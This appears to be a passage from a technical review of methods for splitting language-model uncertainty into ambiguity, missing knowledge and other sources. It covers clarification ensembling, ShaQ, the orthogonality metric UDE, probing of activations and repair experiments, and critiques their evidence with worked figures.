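Detecting an ambiguous question is easier than showing that ambiguity makes the model uncertain. A model that always interprets an ambiguous question the same way can answer it with complete confidence. Clarification ensembling would still give that question a high uncertainty score, because it calculates total uncertainty as the entropy of the pooled answers to the clarified versions and doesn't use the answers to the original question.

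The difference is large in Hou and colleagues' results. For ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, the answers to the original wording had an average entropy of 0.47. The part of the uncertainty attributed to ambiguity averaged 0.67 with GPT-4's clarifications and 1.52 with the dataset's. Both figures are larger than the total they are supposed to be part of, so much of this "aleatoric uncertainty" was never in the model's answers to the question as asked. The clarifications introduced it by making the model consider readings it would otherwise have ignored.

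The Matthau example shows why this matters for source attribution. Suppose the model takes "first movie" to mean first credited role unless told otherwise. It then answers the original question with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, an entropy of 0.469 bits. Its entropy is still 0.469 bits after either clarification. Clarifying therefore doesn't reduce the model's entropy, although the decomposition attributes 0.531 bits to ambiguity.

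The average drop in entropy from clarifying a question is the entropy of the original answers minus the average entropy after clarification. This equals the disagreement term only when the original answers have the same entropy as the pooled ones. When they don't, a high disagreement term doesn't explain why the model's answers vary, but it can still be useful as a sign that the answer depends on something the user hasn't specified and that the model should probably ask about it.

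### When a clarification adds knowledge

Clarifying a question is an intervention, so this method is better placed to provide causal evidence than a formula applied to one set of answers. But language models write the clarifications, and these can add facts as well as settle what the question means.

In the AmbigQA experiment, GPT-4 wrote clarifications for the weaker GPT-3.5. The instructions for the fine-tuned clarification model require the added conditions to be based on real-world facts. Suppose a question has only one reading, but the answering model doesn't know whether the answer is *The Kentuckian* or *The Gangster*. If one clarification mentions a 1955 western and another mentions a crime film, each may lead the model to favour a different title. The two titles could again have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under one clarification and 0.1 and 0.9 under the other. The method would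 then attribute 0.531 bits of uncertainty to ambiguity, even though the uncertainty came from missing knowledge.

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) proposes stricter requirements. A clarification must determine a single answer and preserve the meaning of the original question. "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film The Jungle Book?" is a valid clarification of a question that didn't specify the film. Asking who voiced Mowgli in the same film is just as clear but changes the meaning. These requirements rule out vague and irrelevant clarifications, but a clarification that meets them can still contain the answer. Walha and colleagues address this by telling their clarification model not to include possible answers. This should reduce leaks, though a date or a genre may still reveal the answer.

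Sometimes a clarification has to add knowledge. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) includes a test on stories with sentences deleted. Rewording the question can't restore what those sentences contained, so each clarification supplies a concrete fact about the story. The model that writes these facts sees neither the deleted sentences nor the correct answer, so it has to make up plausible details. Disagreement between the resulting answers shows that the answer depends on the missing passage. But because each clarification here also supplies evidence, the score can't separate an underspecified request from missing evidence.

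### Later ways of dividing uncertainty

Walha and colleagues' spectral method also varies the clarifications but measures entropy differently. Ordinary answer entropy treats two answers as either the same or different, so "extremely high" and "somewhat high" may count as completely separate. The spectral method gives each pair of answers a similarity between 0 and 1, based on numerical representations of their meaning. It puts the similarities in a matrix, divides by the number of answers, and takes the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues (numbers that summarise how many distinct directions the answers spread in). For two answers with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. The entropy is 0 bits for identical answers, 0.469 bits for answers with a similarity of 0.8, and 1 bit for unrelated answers.

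On AmbigInst, this raised the AUROC for detecting ambiguity from 0.72 to 0.86 with Phi-4 and from 0.70 to 0.86 with LLaMA 4 Maverick. On AmbigQA, the gain was 0.06 with Phi-4 and 0.01 with LLaMA 4 Maverick. A better measure of disagreement can't correct for clarifications that miss the ambiguity or reveal the answer.

*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) returns to the classical labels, epistemic and aleatoric. In in-context learning, the prompt contains worked examples from which the model has to infer the pattern. These examples serve as training data, so any uncertainty that more examples would remove is epistemic. The method adds one extra input to the prompt, has the model generate possible answers to it, and measures the model's uncertainty (entropy) about the original target given each answer. If the entropy falls from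 1 bit to an average of 0.7, at least 0.3 bits are epistemic and at most 0.7 are aleatoric. The researchers try several extra inputs and keep the lowest average.

These bounds assume that the model learns from examples as a Bayesian reasoner would, so the order of the examples makes no difference. Language models don't quite behave this way, so Jayasekera and colleagues average over shuffled prompts and reject extra inputs that change the original prediction too much.

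They then added real examples in an artificial classification problem. The epistemic part fell for every test input, while the aleatoric part stayed fairly stable and was highest at the boundary between the two classes. This comes closer to selectivity than Hou and colleagues' repeated clarification, because the researchers tracked both parts and the added examples mainly reduced the epistemic part, as they should have. The results were weaker for natural questions. When the researchers tried to detect questions from an unfamiliar dataset, the epistemic part did better than total uncertainty in four of six dataset pairings. But in three of the six, its AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

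Lee and colleagues' method, ShaQ, attributes uncertainty to particular phrases. In their example, "the man in the suit" walks into "the bank", and the question is whether he went to deposit money. He could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or a riverbank. Language models pick out the ambiguous phrases, write possible meanings for each, and answer the question under every combination. ShaQ then divides the disagreement term among the phrases using Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing a joint payoff among players.

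Suppose that clarifying "the man in the suit" alone removes 0.1 bits of uncertainty, clarifying "the bank" alone removes 0.3, and clarifying both removes 0.6. Clarifying the man removes 0.1 bits if done first and 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 if done second, so his Shapley value is the average, 0.2. Clarifying the bank removes 0.3 bits if done first and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 if done second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. The two values add up to 0.6, the total removed by clarifying both.

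ShaQ's clearest gain was on AmbiEnt, a dataset of sentence pairs in which an ambiguity can change whether one sentence follows from the other. With GPT-5.4 mini, ShaQ detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for clarification ensembling.

ShaQ asks the model only about fully clarified versions of a question, then pools the answers to estimate what would happen if some phrases stayed ambiguous. This pooling guarantees that clarifying another phrase never increases average entropy. Lee and colleagues chose this approach because measuring the effect of clarifying each phrase separately can produce negative contributions, which they regard as estimation errors. But a negative contribution could also be real, because the model may know less about a more specific question.

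### Testing the attribution by rewriting the question

Each method implies a different prediction about what would reduce uncertainty.

| Method | What varies | Label for the disagreement | What should reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical decomposition | Model weights | Epistemic | More training data |
| Clarification ensembling and the spectral method | Reading of the question | Aleatoric | Clarifying the question |
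| Variational method | An extra worked example | Epistemic | More examples in the prompt |
| ShaQ | Reading of each phrase | Aleatoric | Clarifying that phrase |

Lee and colleagues tested the predictions about clarification on ambiguous AmbigQA questions that had high uncertainty scores. A language model acting as a user rewrote each question after seeing either a method's uncertainty score or ShaQ's scores for individual phrases. The researchers then compared the answer entropy before rewriting, which was about 0.375, with the entropy afterward.

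| Guidance for the rewrite | Change in answer entropy | Words edited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer entropy | −0.033 | 6.5 |
| Varying the worked examples | +0.008 | 7.5 |
| Clarification ensembling | +0.063 | 6.8 |
| ShaQ | −0.039 | 5.5 |

Rewrites guided by clarification ensembling made the answers more varied. This can happen because the score describes the pooled answers and doesn't identify which part of the question to change. ShaQ reduced this variation the most, with the fewest edits, and also ranked first in five other, overlapping selections of questions.

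But the reduction was only about 10% of the starting entropy. ShaQ was only 0.006 better than answer entropy, which doesn't indicate where the uncertainty comes from. The reported averages also suggest a sample of just 33 questions. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that knowing the source of the uncertainty helped.

Lee and colleagues also didn't run the other half of a crossed-repair test, which would supply missing facts for the same questions, so we don't know whether that would have reduced the entropy more than clarification did. They didn't compare questions with a high disagreement term and a low remainder against questions with the opposite pattern, either. If the two scores are strongly correlated, few questions will be high on one and low on the other, which would make that comparison difficult.

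## Do the two kinds of uncertainty separate in practice?

A decomposition always produces two numbers, but both may carry the same information. If the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rise and fall together from one input to the next, a user can't use them to decide whether to clarify the question or find a better model. Researchers first studied this on a large scale with image classifiers, where ambiguity is easier to measure because several people can label the same picture, and their disagreement provides a measure of ambiguity that doesn't depend on the model.

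### The ImageNet benchmark

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compares 19 ways of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and 18 of them on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Twelve of the methods give several plausible predictions for each image, for instance by training five networks separately. For these twelve, the researchers split the uncertainty with the classical decomposition, which treats the average entropy of the predictions as aleatoric and the disagreement between them as epistemic.

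They then calculated the rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet, the correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across the twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them.

Even perfect estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty would be somewhat correlated, because ambiguous photographs are relatively rare in ImageNet and networks therefore tend to learn less about them. To see how much correlation this could explain, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the networks' epistemic estimates with the disagreement between human annotators. The correlation was at most 0.45, so they attributed the much higher correlations between the networks' two estimates to the decomposition formulas.

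This check is weaker than it looks because nearly all the uncertainty estimates in the benchmark, even the best for detecting ambiguity, had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with annotator disagreement. A correlation of 0.45 is therefore about as high as any estimate reached, and the true overlap between the two sources could be larger.

There is better evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated on ImageNet, at least when each has a score designed for it. The Mahalanobis method measures how far a network's internal representation of an image is from those of the training images. It was the best method for detecting corrupted images, a common test of epistemic uncertainty, and its scores were unrelated to annotator disagreement. Its rank correlation with the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions was only 0.15. But the researchers had tuned the method on corruptions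 of the same severity, and it lost its advantage when the corruption became more severe.

### Changing one source at a time

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues argue in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2026) that correlation is the wrong test of whether the two kinds of uncertainty separate. If the images a network knows least about are also the most ambiguous, accurate estimates of the two have to be correlated. Checking that each estimate rises with its own source isn't enough either, because total uncertainty rises with both sources and would pass both checks without separating them.

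Their alternative, which they first posted in 2024, uses the same logic as the crossed-repair test. It changes one source and checks that the estimate of the other stays still, a property they call orthogonality. It consists of two experiments:

- **Dataset size:** The researchers train networks on between 1% and 100% of the data. With more data, the epistemic estimate should fall and the aleatoric estimate should stay the same.
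- **Label noise:** They shuffle between 0% and 100% of the training labels. With more noise, the aleatoric estimate should rise and the epistemic estimate should stay roughly the same.

In both experiments, the loss of accuracy serves as the measure of how much the source has changed. The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error (UDE) then averages four errors:

UDE = ¼ ( |ρ(*a*, *A*) − 1| + |ρ(*e*, *E*) − 1| + |ρ(*a*, *E*)| + |ρ(*e*, *A*)| )

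Here *a* and *e* are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, *A* and *E* are the true sources, and ρ is the Pearson correlation. Perfect separation scores 0. A method that reported total uncertainty as both estimates would have four correlations of 1 and score 0.5.

An ensemble of networks trained from scratch on ImageNet scored 0.248 with the classical decomposition. Three of the four errors were below 0.03, but the other, |ρ(*a*, *E*)|, was 0.947. The epistemic estimate tracked the amount of training data and not label noise, as it should, but the aleatoric estimate tracked both. In this case, a user could take a change in the epistemic estimate as a sign of missing knowledge, but could not tell whether a change in the aleatoric estimate came from ambiguity, noise or missing knowledge.

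Results were less encouraging on four smaller datasets, where the classical decomposition had an average UDE of 0.36 to 0.46, depending on how the researchers generated the different predictions. Another method, which has the network predict its own noise level, did worse, at 0.51 to 0.73.

One problem is that the formula forces one part to be low when the other is high, even if both sources of uncertainty are strong. With two possible answers, total entropy can't exceed 1 bit, so an aleatoric estimate of 0.9 bits leaves at most 0.1 bits for the epistemic part.

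The most worrying result for language models comes from an ensemble whose members share a pretrained network. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of one ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10. The ensemble had a UDE of 0.545, slightly worse than using total uncertainty as the estimate of both kinds, while networks trained from scratch had a UDE of 0.332. The fine-tuned ensemble's epistemic estimates were very small. Ensembles of language models also often start from a single pretrained model, because training several from scratch is expensive.

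The UDE also uses averages over whole datasets. A good score doesn't guarantee that the formula identifies the right source for a particular image.

### Conflicting definitions

Part of the difficulty is that researchers disagree about what the estimates should measure. Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought with conflicting principles. They illustrate the conflict with a model that has to predict a yes-or-no outcome and has ruled out all but two possibilities: the answer is certainly yes, or it is certainly no. Its epistemic uncertainty depends on the definition:

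- If it means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, it is 1 bit, the maximum.
- If it means the number of possibilities that remain, it is close to zero, because only two are left.
- If it means distance from the training data, the example doesn't contain enough information to say.

Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem. Suppose someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. Some error will remain however much data they collect, but fitting a curve instead would reduce it, so the error is irreducible only if the model must be a straight line. Many methods define epistemic uncertainty as the total minus the aleatoric part, so counting this error as aleatoric changes both numbers.

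Whether uncertainty is labeled epistemic or aleatoric also depends on whether the model can ask a question, as in the Harry Potter example, so the label can change repeatedly during a conversation. The uncertainty becomes aleatoric when the model stops asking questions, and epistemic again if it generates another.

Kirchhof and colleagues also cite the high correlations on ImageNet. The objection from de Jong and colleagues weakens that part of their case, but the conflict between definitions doesn't depend on any measurement.

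Kirchhof and colleagues instead propose three directions for research on language models. The first is to measure uncertainty about which task the user has in mind and which details are missing. The second is to study which follow-up questions a model should ask and when it should stop. The third is to have the model explain its remaining uncertainty in words, including which answers it is choosing between, why, and what would settle the matter. Such an explanation is a source attribution, and they warn that it should reflect the model's internal state, not repeat a list of possibilities that was common in its training data.

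They would keep the old terms for some purposes. The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is still useful for choosing training data, and a number is better than an explanation when another program has to act on the uncertainty.

### Predicting where a larger model would be confident

There is also evidence that language models internally represent something like the traditional distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) studied uncertainty about single tokens. A model's uncertainty about what follows "Vänern is the largest lake in" is epistemic, because only one country is correct. If the text is just "Vänern is", the uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, because many continuations are reasonable.

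For ordinary text, nobody knows the true probability of each next token. Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model's predictions as a substitute, because models trained with more computing power generally predict text better. If a small model is unsure and a larger one is confident, the small model's uncertainty was probably reducible.

In "Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models", Ahdritz et al. selected tokens where LLaMA 7B's predictions had an entropy between 2 and 3 bits, then ran the same text through LLaMA 30B or 65B. If the larger model's entropy was close to zero, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. If it was also between 2 and 3 bits, they labelled it aleatoric. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier on the small model's internal activations, to predict the label without access to the larger model.

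On new Wikipedia articles, the probes had an AUROC of 0.94 with the 30B model and 0.93 with the 65B model. The small model's own entropy had an AUROC of only 0.54, because all the selected tokens had similar entropy. The researchers also balanced the tokens that came immediately before, so that the probe couldn't rely on cues such as a full stop. The same Wikipedia-trained probes scored between 0.79 and 0.88 on computer code, European Parliament proceedings and a question-and-answer site. Results were weaker for Pythia, another family of models, with an AUROC of 0.87 on Wikipedia and 0.67 on code.

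This doesn't contradict the ImageNet benchmark, whose decompositions used only the networks' predictions. A model's activations can contain information about the source of its uncertainty that its output probabilities don't.

These labels can be wrong, however, because they depend on what the larger model knows. If neither model knows a fact, both will be unsure and the label will be "aleatoric", even though the fact is knowable. If the larger model has memorised an unpredictable passage, it will be confident, and the small model's uncertainty will be wrongly labelled "epistemic". Ahdritz and colleagues reduced the second problem by using articles created after the models' training data ended. They also tried to build a test with known labels by pairing questions about who wrote a book with requests to name a book by an author, but they couldn't write prompts that were varied enough.

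Choosing only clear-cut cases also made the task easier. When the researchers included tokens for which the larger model had intermediate entropy, accuracy fell from about 85% to 75%. In their summary of the work, they say the probes still miss too many epistemic tokens in realistic text to be practical.

The probe experiments also compare different tokens rather than changing the source of uncertainty for any one token. The tokens labelled epistemic were often names, dates and technical terms, so a probe might partly be detecting that one of these comes next. The probes also worked on other kinds of text, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

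A second method in the same paper is closer to an intervention. It completes the sentence with one of the model's own guesses and places the result before the original prompt. The model should be more likely to copy the guess when it lacks a fact than when many continuations are acceptable.

In the researchers' illustration, a model gives Sweden and Norway probabilities of 0.4 each and Europe 0.2. After reading that Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden, it gives Sweden 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, which lowers the entropy from 1.52 bits to 0.57. Reading that the lake is in Norway instead raises Norway to 0.9 and lowers the entropy by the same amount, so the method doesn't depend on the guess being true.

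For LLaMA 7B, this method predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy alone. It failed on Pythia models, which seem to repeat what is in their prompt regardless of the kind of uncertainty. So in a repair test, a rise in confidence after someone supplies a fact is weak evidence of missing knowledge if the model copies everything in its prompt.

### Separating three sources in language models

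More recent studies replace the two categories with three. Taparia and colleagues estimate input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness, which comes from the random choice of tokens. They vary one factor at a time and hold the other two fixed:

- For input ambiguity, one model answers five paraphrases of the question, always choosing the most likely token.
- For knowledge gaps, five versions of the model answer the original question, again choosing the most likely token. The versions differ only in the random seed used for fine-tuning.
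- For decoding randomness, one model answers the original question five times with random sampling.

Each score is the entropy of the five answers. But varying these factors doesn't necessarily isolate the sources of uncertainty they are named after. A good paraphrase preserves any ambiguity in the question, so the first score mainly measures sensitivity to wording. Random sampling can reveal uncertainty that has another source. When asked who voiced Gomez in the *Addams Family* cartoons, Gemma 3 27B always answered John Astin when it chose the most likely tokens, but sometimes answered Ted Cassidy when it sampled at random. Turning off sampling removes the wrong answer but doesn't explain why the model gave it enough probability to be sampled.

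The researchers tested how well each score predicted wrong answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The table gives the AUROC.

| Dataset and model | Input ambiguity | Knowledge gaps | Decoding randomness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
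| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The knowledge score predicted errors no better than guessing on trivia, where missing knowledge should be a major cause of errors. A likely reason is that all five versions came from the same pretrained model, so they would share most of its gaps and could agree on the same wrong answer, much like the pretrained image classifiers that de Jong and colleagues tested. Predicting errors is also different from identifying their source, since a wrong answer might have a high input score even if no clarification would fix it.

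*Why Don't You Know?* introduces the sources of uncertainty directly, using matched versions of each question. GPT-5 wrote the versions and human annotators checked and edited them, producing 539 sets of three. The paper then tests 16 existing uncertainty scores on five models.

The table shows how well four of these scores pick out bad answers, averaged over the models. The measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a score no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Missing knowledge can affect the answers in every column.

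| Score | Missing knowledge only | With several valid answers | With ambiguous questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token-probability confidence | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Answer entropy, grouped by meaning | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Semantic density combines token probabilities with the similarity of sampled answers. On average, all 16 scores tracked answer quality less well when missing knowledge was not the only source of uncertainty, although a few improved slightly for two of the models when there were several valid answers. A smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same general decline.

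If a model divides its probability equally among four correct answers, its entropy is 2 bits even if it knows all four, the same as if it were guessing among four equally likely possibilities. When questions were ambiguous, models almost never asked for clarification. They usually settled on one reading, and their uncertainty was lower than when they gave wrong answers to clear questions. A model can therefore be right that a question is ambiguous even if the ambiguity doesn't explain its confidence.

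The matched questions come close to varying one source of uncertainty while holding the others fixed, but the definition of a correct answer also changes. For an ambiguous question, only a request for clarification counts as correct, so the scores are tested on a different kind of failure. This change may explain some of the decline in the last column.

### Adding a term for missing information

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* varies both the clarification and the model. It divides the total into three parts:

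- **Specification uncertainty** is the disagreement between answers to different clarifications, measured within each model. Clarifying the input should reduce it.
- **Epistemic uncertainty** is the disagreement between models. A better model should reduce it.
- **Residual aleatoric uncertainty** is what remains for a single model after clarification. If it is high, the model should decline to answer.

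The third part is where uncertainty about a fair coin toss belongs, which input clarification ensembling would count as epistemic.

In the test on stories with deleted passages, specification uncertainty distinguished damaged stories from intact ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, depending on the models. The other two parts scored between 0.52 and 0.58. But total uncertainty calculated without clarifications reached 0.73 to 0.78, so the improvement was small. On the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, specification uncertainty scored 0.60 to 0.67, while total uncertainty without clarifications scored close to chance.

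The most direct test of the three-part split uses photographs. The researchers hid part of each picture while keeping the question and the correct answer fixed. An image generator then filled the gap in five ways, and the completed pictures served as the clarifications. As the hidden area grew, nearly all the added uncertainty went into the specification part, the only one whose share of the total increased. In the classical decomposition of the masked pictures, both parts grew and their shares hardly changed, so these results did not show that the new uncertainty came from missing information.

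This experiment varies one source of uncertainty, holds the others fixed and tracks all three estimates. But the method partly guarantees the result. The image generator can fill a larger gap in more ways, so the completed pictures differ more, and so do the answers. The estimate of specification uncertainty could therefore rise even if the models were completely confident in their answers about the masked picture. The experiment also tests only one of the three sources. Changing what the models know while leaving the picture intact would show whether the epistemic estimate rises and the specification estimate stays the same.

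## Diagnosing the source from disagreement, then repairing it

Uncertainty decompositions use how often a model's answers agree, but not the explanations that accompany them. Nan and colleagues use a second language model to read the answers and identify the source of their disagreement. They then repair that source and check whether the first model's answers become more consistent.

### Reading the disagreement

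The method has three steps:

1. The target model answers a question ten times. The researchers keep the question only if its answer entropy is above 0.89 bits.
2. An auxiliary model reads the question and all ten answers, then attributes the disagreement to question ambiguity, a knowledge gap, or both.
3. If there is a knowledge gap, the auxiliary model names the missing fact or concept.

A 7–3 split between two answers has an entropy of 0.88 bits, just below the threshold, while a 6–4 split has 0.97 bits and passes. The researchers used agreement among samples because it predicted errors best in a preliminary test. For Llama3-8B on school mathematics, agreement had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.69 for token-probability confidence and 0.64 for stated confidence. The resulting labels therefore explain answer entropy and may not apply to the confidence a model states.

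The main auxiliary model is o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Its prompt attributes the answers to a fictional person called Tom, because earlier research suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own.

One of the paper's examples is the question "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Some answers name Arthur Meighen and mention that he took office in July, while others name Robert Borden and mention that he served until July. The answers are factually consistent but based on different readings of "in 1920," so the uncertainty comes from ambiguity.

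In another example, the question asks which energy transformations occur when someone turns on a battery-operated flashlight. Five answers start with electrical energy and five with chemical energy, so they disagree about what a battery stores. The auxiliary model identifies this as the missing knowledge. A reader can use the explanations to distinguish this kind of split from one caused by ambiguity, which isn't possible with an entropy score alone.

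A model that invents details can make a question look more ambiguous than it is, which makes the source of uncertainty harder to diagnose. When asked who played Tony in the British sitcom *Only Fools and Horses*, Llama3-8B named five different actors and gave Tony several surnames, including Mullen, Angelino and Carpenter. These answers could mean that the series has several Tonys or that the model was making them up. The auxiliary model chose "both", partly because the question didn't specify which Tony it meant.

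### Clarifying the questions

The first repair test used AmbigQA and OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions on elementary science. A language model rewrote each high-entropy question to clarify any unclear names, dates, places or answer types, and the target model answered the new version ten times. The table shows how much the average entropy fell for each label. In the last two rows, Llama3-8B was also the auxiliary model.

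| Dataset and target model | Auxiliary model | Ambiguity | Both | Knowledge gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AmbigQA, Llama3-8B | o1-mini | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | o1-mini | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama3-8B | o1-mini | 67.1% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | o1-mini | 27.7% | 23.8% | 23.7% |
| AmbigQA, Llama3-8B | Llama3-8B | 27.7% | 22.9% | 21.4% |
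| OpenBookQA, Llama3-8B | Llama3-8B | 67.7% | 63.6% | 46.7% |

In all six rows, clarification helped most with questions labelled ambiguous and least with those labelled as knowledge gaps, as we would expect if the labels are informative. Random labels would be unlikely to produce the same order every time, even though the rows aren't fully independent.

The replication with one model in both roles shows that the pattern doesn't depend on a stronger auxiliary model, but on AmbigQA the gap between the ambiguity and knowledge-gap labels was only half as large as with o1-mini. The replication also doesn't test introspection, because Llama3-8B read "Tom's" answers as text, as any other model could.

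Clarification consistently removed less entropy from questions labelled as knowledge gaps than from questions labelled ambiguous, but still 61% to 89% as much, measured in bits. For GPT-3.5 on OpenBookQA, the reductions were 0.29 bits for knowledge gaps and 0.32 bits for ambiguous questions. Nan and colleagues suggest that clarification also helps a model understand questions that it lacks the knowledge to answer. At least three other explanations are possible.

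One possible explanation is that the auxiliary model mislabelled some questions. Another is that the clarifications supplied knowledge, as they can in input clarification ensembling, because the instructions call for conditions or explanations "grounded in real-world facts".

The third is how the researchers selected the questions. Suppose a model gives one answer to a question 80% of the time and another answer 20% of the time. About one time in eight, its ten samples will split evenly enough to pass the entropy threshold, and their entropy will then average 0.98 bits. If the model answers the same question ten more times, the expected entropy is 0.64 bits, a fall of 35% without any clarification. The effect is probably smaller for questions far above the threshold. It could occur under all three labels, so it better explains why every percentage is high than why they differ.

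Resampling the original questions would show how much of the reduction comes from selection. The experiment may already include some of this evidence, because the rewriter is told to leave questions unchanged if they seem clear, but the researchers don't report results for those questions separately. If the rewriter changed fewer of the questions labelled as knowledge gaps, the amount of text added could also explain part of the difference between labels.

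The paper and its appendices don't report significance tests or the number of questions that received each label. This matters most for the smallest differences. If each label had 50 questions and the change in entropy had a standard deviation of 0.6 bits, the difference between two labels would have a standard error of 0.12 bits, three times the difference of 0.04 observed for GPT-3.5 on OpenBookQA.

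### Supplying the missing fact

The second test used physics and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style dataset with up to ten options per question. The auxiliary model named the missing concept, a web search retrieved a passage about it, and the target model answered again with the passage in its prompt.

| Subject and target model | Entropy before and after | Accuracy before and after |
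| --- | --- | --- |
| Physics, Llama3-8B | 1.83 → 1.59 | 28.3% → 34.8% |
| Physics, GPT-3.5 | 1.81 → 1.65 | 39.4% → 43.5% |
| Physics, GPT-4o | 1.76 → 0.94 | 29.6% → 72.2% |
| Physics, o1-mini | 1.39 → 1.05 | 50.0% → 70.8% |
| Chemistry, Llama3-8B | 1.90 → 1.64 | 30.8% → 35.9% |
| Chemistry, GPT-3.5 | 1.88 → 1.63 | 41.7% → 50.0% |
| Chemistry, GPT-4o | 1.77 → 0.71 | 37.0% → 74.1% |
| Chemistry, o1-mini | 1.58 → 1.33 | 52.2% → 56.5% |

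GPT-4o's entropy on physics questions fell by 46.5%, compared with 13.3% for Llama3-8B. GPT-4o's accuracy percentages are consistent with 16 correct answers out of 54 before and 39 after, a change that is hard to attribute to chance. The chemistry results for o1-mini are consistent with a sample of only 23 questions, which would mean it improved by one correct answer.

In an appendix, the researchers replaced the web passages with explanations of the missing concept written by o1-mini. GPT-4o improved much less than it had with the web passages. Its accuracy rose from 35.7% to 50.0% in physics and from 34.9% to 35.3% in chemistry. The auxiliary model named the missing concept in both versions, so much of GPT-4o's improvement with the web passages must have depended on their content. The search used only the concept's name, so it is less likely to have simply found the answer to the question.

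The appendix also covers law questions, where entropy fell much more than accuracy rose. Llama3-8B's entropy halved, from 1.35 to 0.67 bits, but its accuracy rose only from 18.1% to 23.2%. GPT-4o's entropy fell from 1.41 to 0.82 bits, and its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The explanations made the models answer more consistently, but the answer they settled on was often wrong.

The diagnosis may be wrong even when a passage leads to the right answer. A model asked how far away the Andromeda Galaxy is split its ten answers among 2.5, 2.1 and 1.7 million light-years. The auxiliary model named the missing knowledge as "Astronomical Distance Measurement Techniques". The retrieved passage, as shortened in the paper, describes seven techniques but doesn't give the distance to Andromeda. Given this passage, the model correctly answered 2.5 million light-years all ten times.

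Five of those answers claim to get the distance from Andromeda's redshift and Hubble's law. That method can't work, because Andromeda is moving towards us. The passage therefore made the model consistent without teaching it a valid way to find the distance. So the fall in entropy from 1.49 bits to zero isn't good evidence that the model had lacked knowledge of these techniques.

Nan and colleagues also checked 20 physics and 20 chemistry questions by hand. With the passages, the model still answered 12 of the physics questions and 11 of the chemistry questions incorrectly, usually because of faulty logic or errors in long calculations. In one example, the model has to find the pH of a mixture of an acid and a base, and the auxiliary model describes the gap as stoichiometric calculation, or working out how much of each substance reacts. But in one of the original answers, the model had already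 calculated the right amount of leftover acid. It then made a mistake when dividing by the volume and got a pH of 3 instead of 4.

The researchers attribute such failures to limits in the model's reasoning and arithmetic, and maintain that the auxiliary model correctly identified the missing knowledge. That is possible, but it makes the diagnosis hard to test, because a successful repair supports it but a failed one can be blamed on the model's inability to use the information. The auxiliary model makes this worse by having no option for limited capability, which Liu and colleagues treat as a separate source of uncertainty.

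### The combinations nobody tested

A crossed-repair test needs both repairs on both kinds of question. Nan and colleagues ran only half of it.

| Label | Clarification | Passage about the missing fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question ambiguity | Tested | Not tested |
| Knowledge gap | Tested | Not tested on the same questions |

The MMLU-Pro experiment doesn't complete the second column. The researchers skipped the labelling step because they considered those questions clear enough, so the experiment tests how well the auxiliary model names a missing concept, not whether it can distinguish missing knowledge from ambiguity. Passages might have reduced entropy just as much for questions labelled ambiguous. It is also unknown whether a passage would have helped more than clarification on any particular question.

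Another missing control is an unrelated passage. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) includes this control in a different setting. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) gives a model retrieved documents along with the question. The researchers asked two models PopQA questions with no passage, an irrelevant passage or a relevant one. One of their scores measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning, with 0 for identical answers.

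| Model | No passage | Irrelevant passage | Relevant passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

For Mistral, an irrelevant passage reduced disagreement nearly as much as a relevant one but did not improve accuracy. The reduction seems to come from questions where the passage changed the model's answer. When Llama 2 kept its original answer, the disagreement score rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.31.

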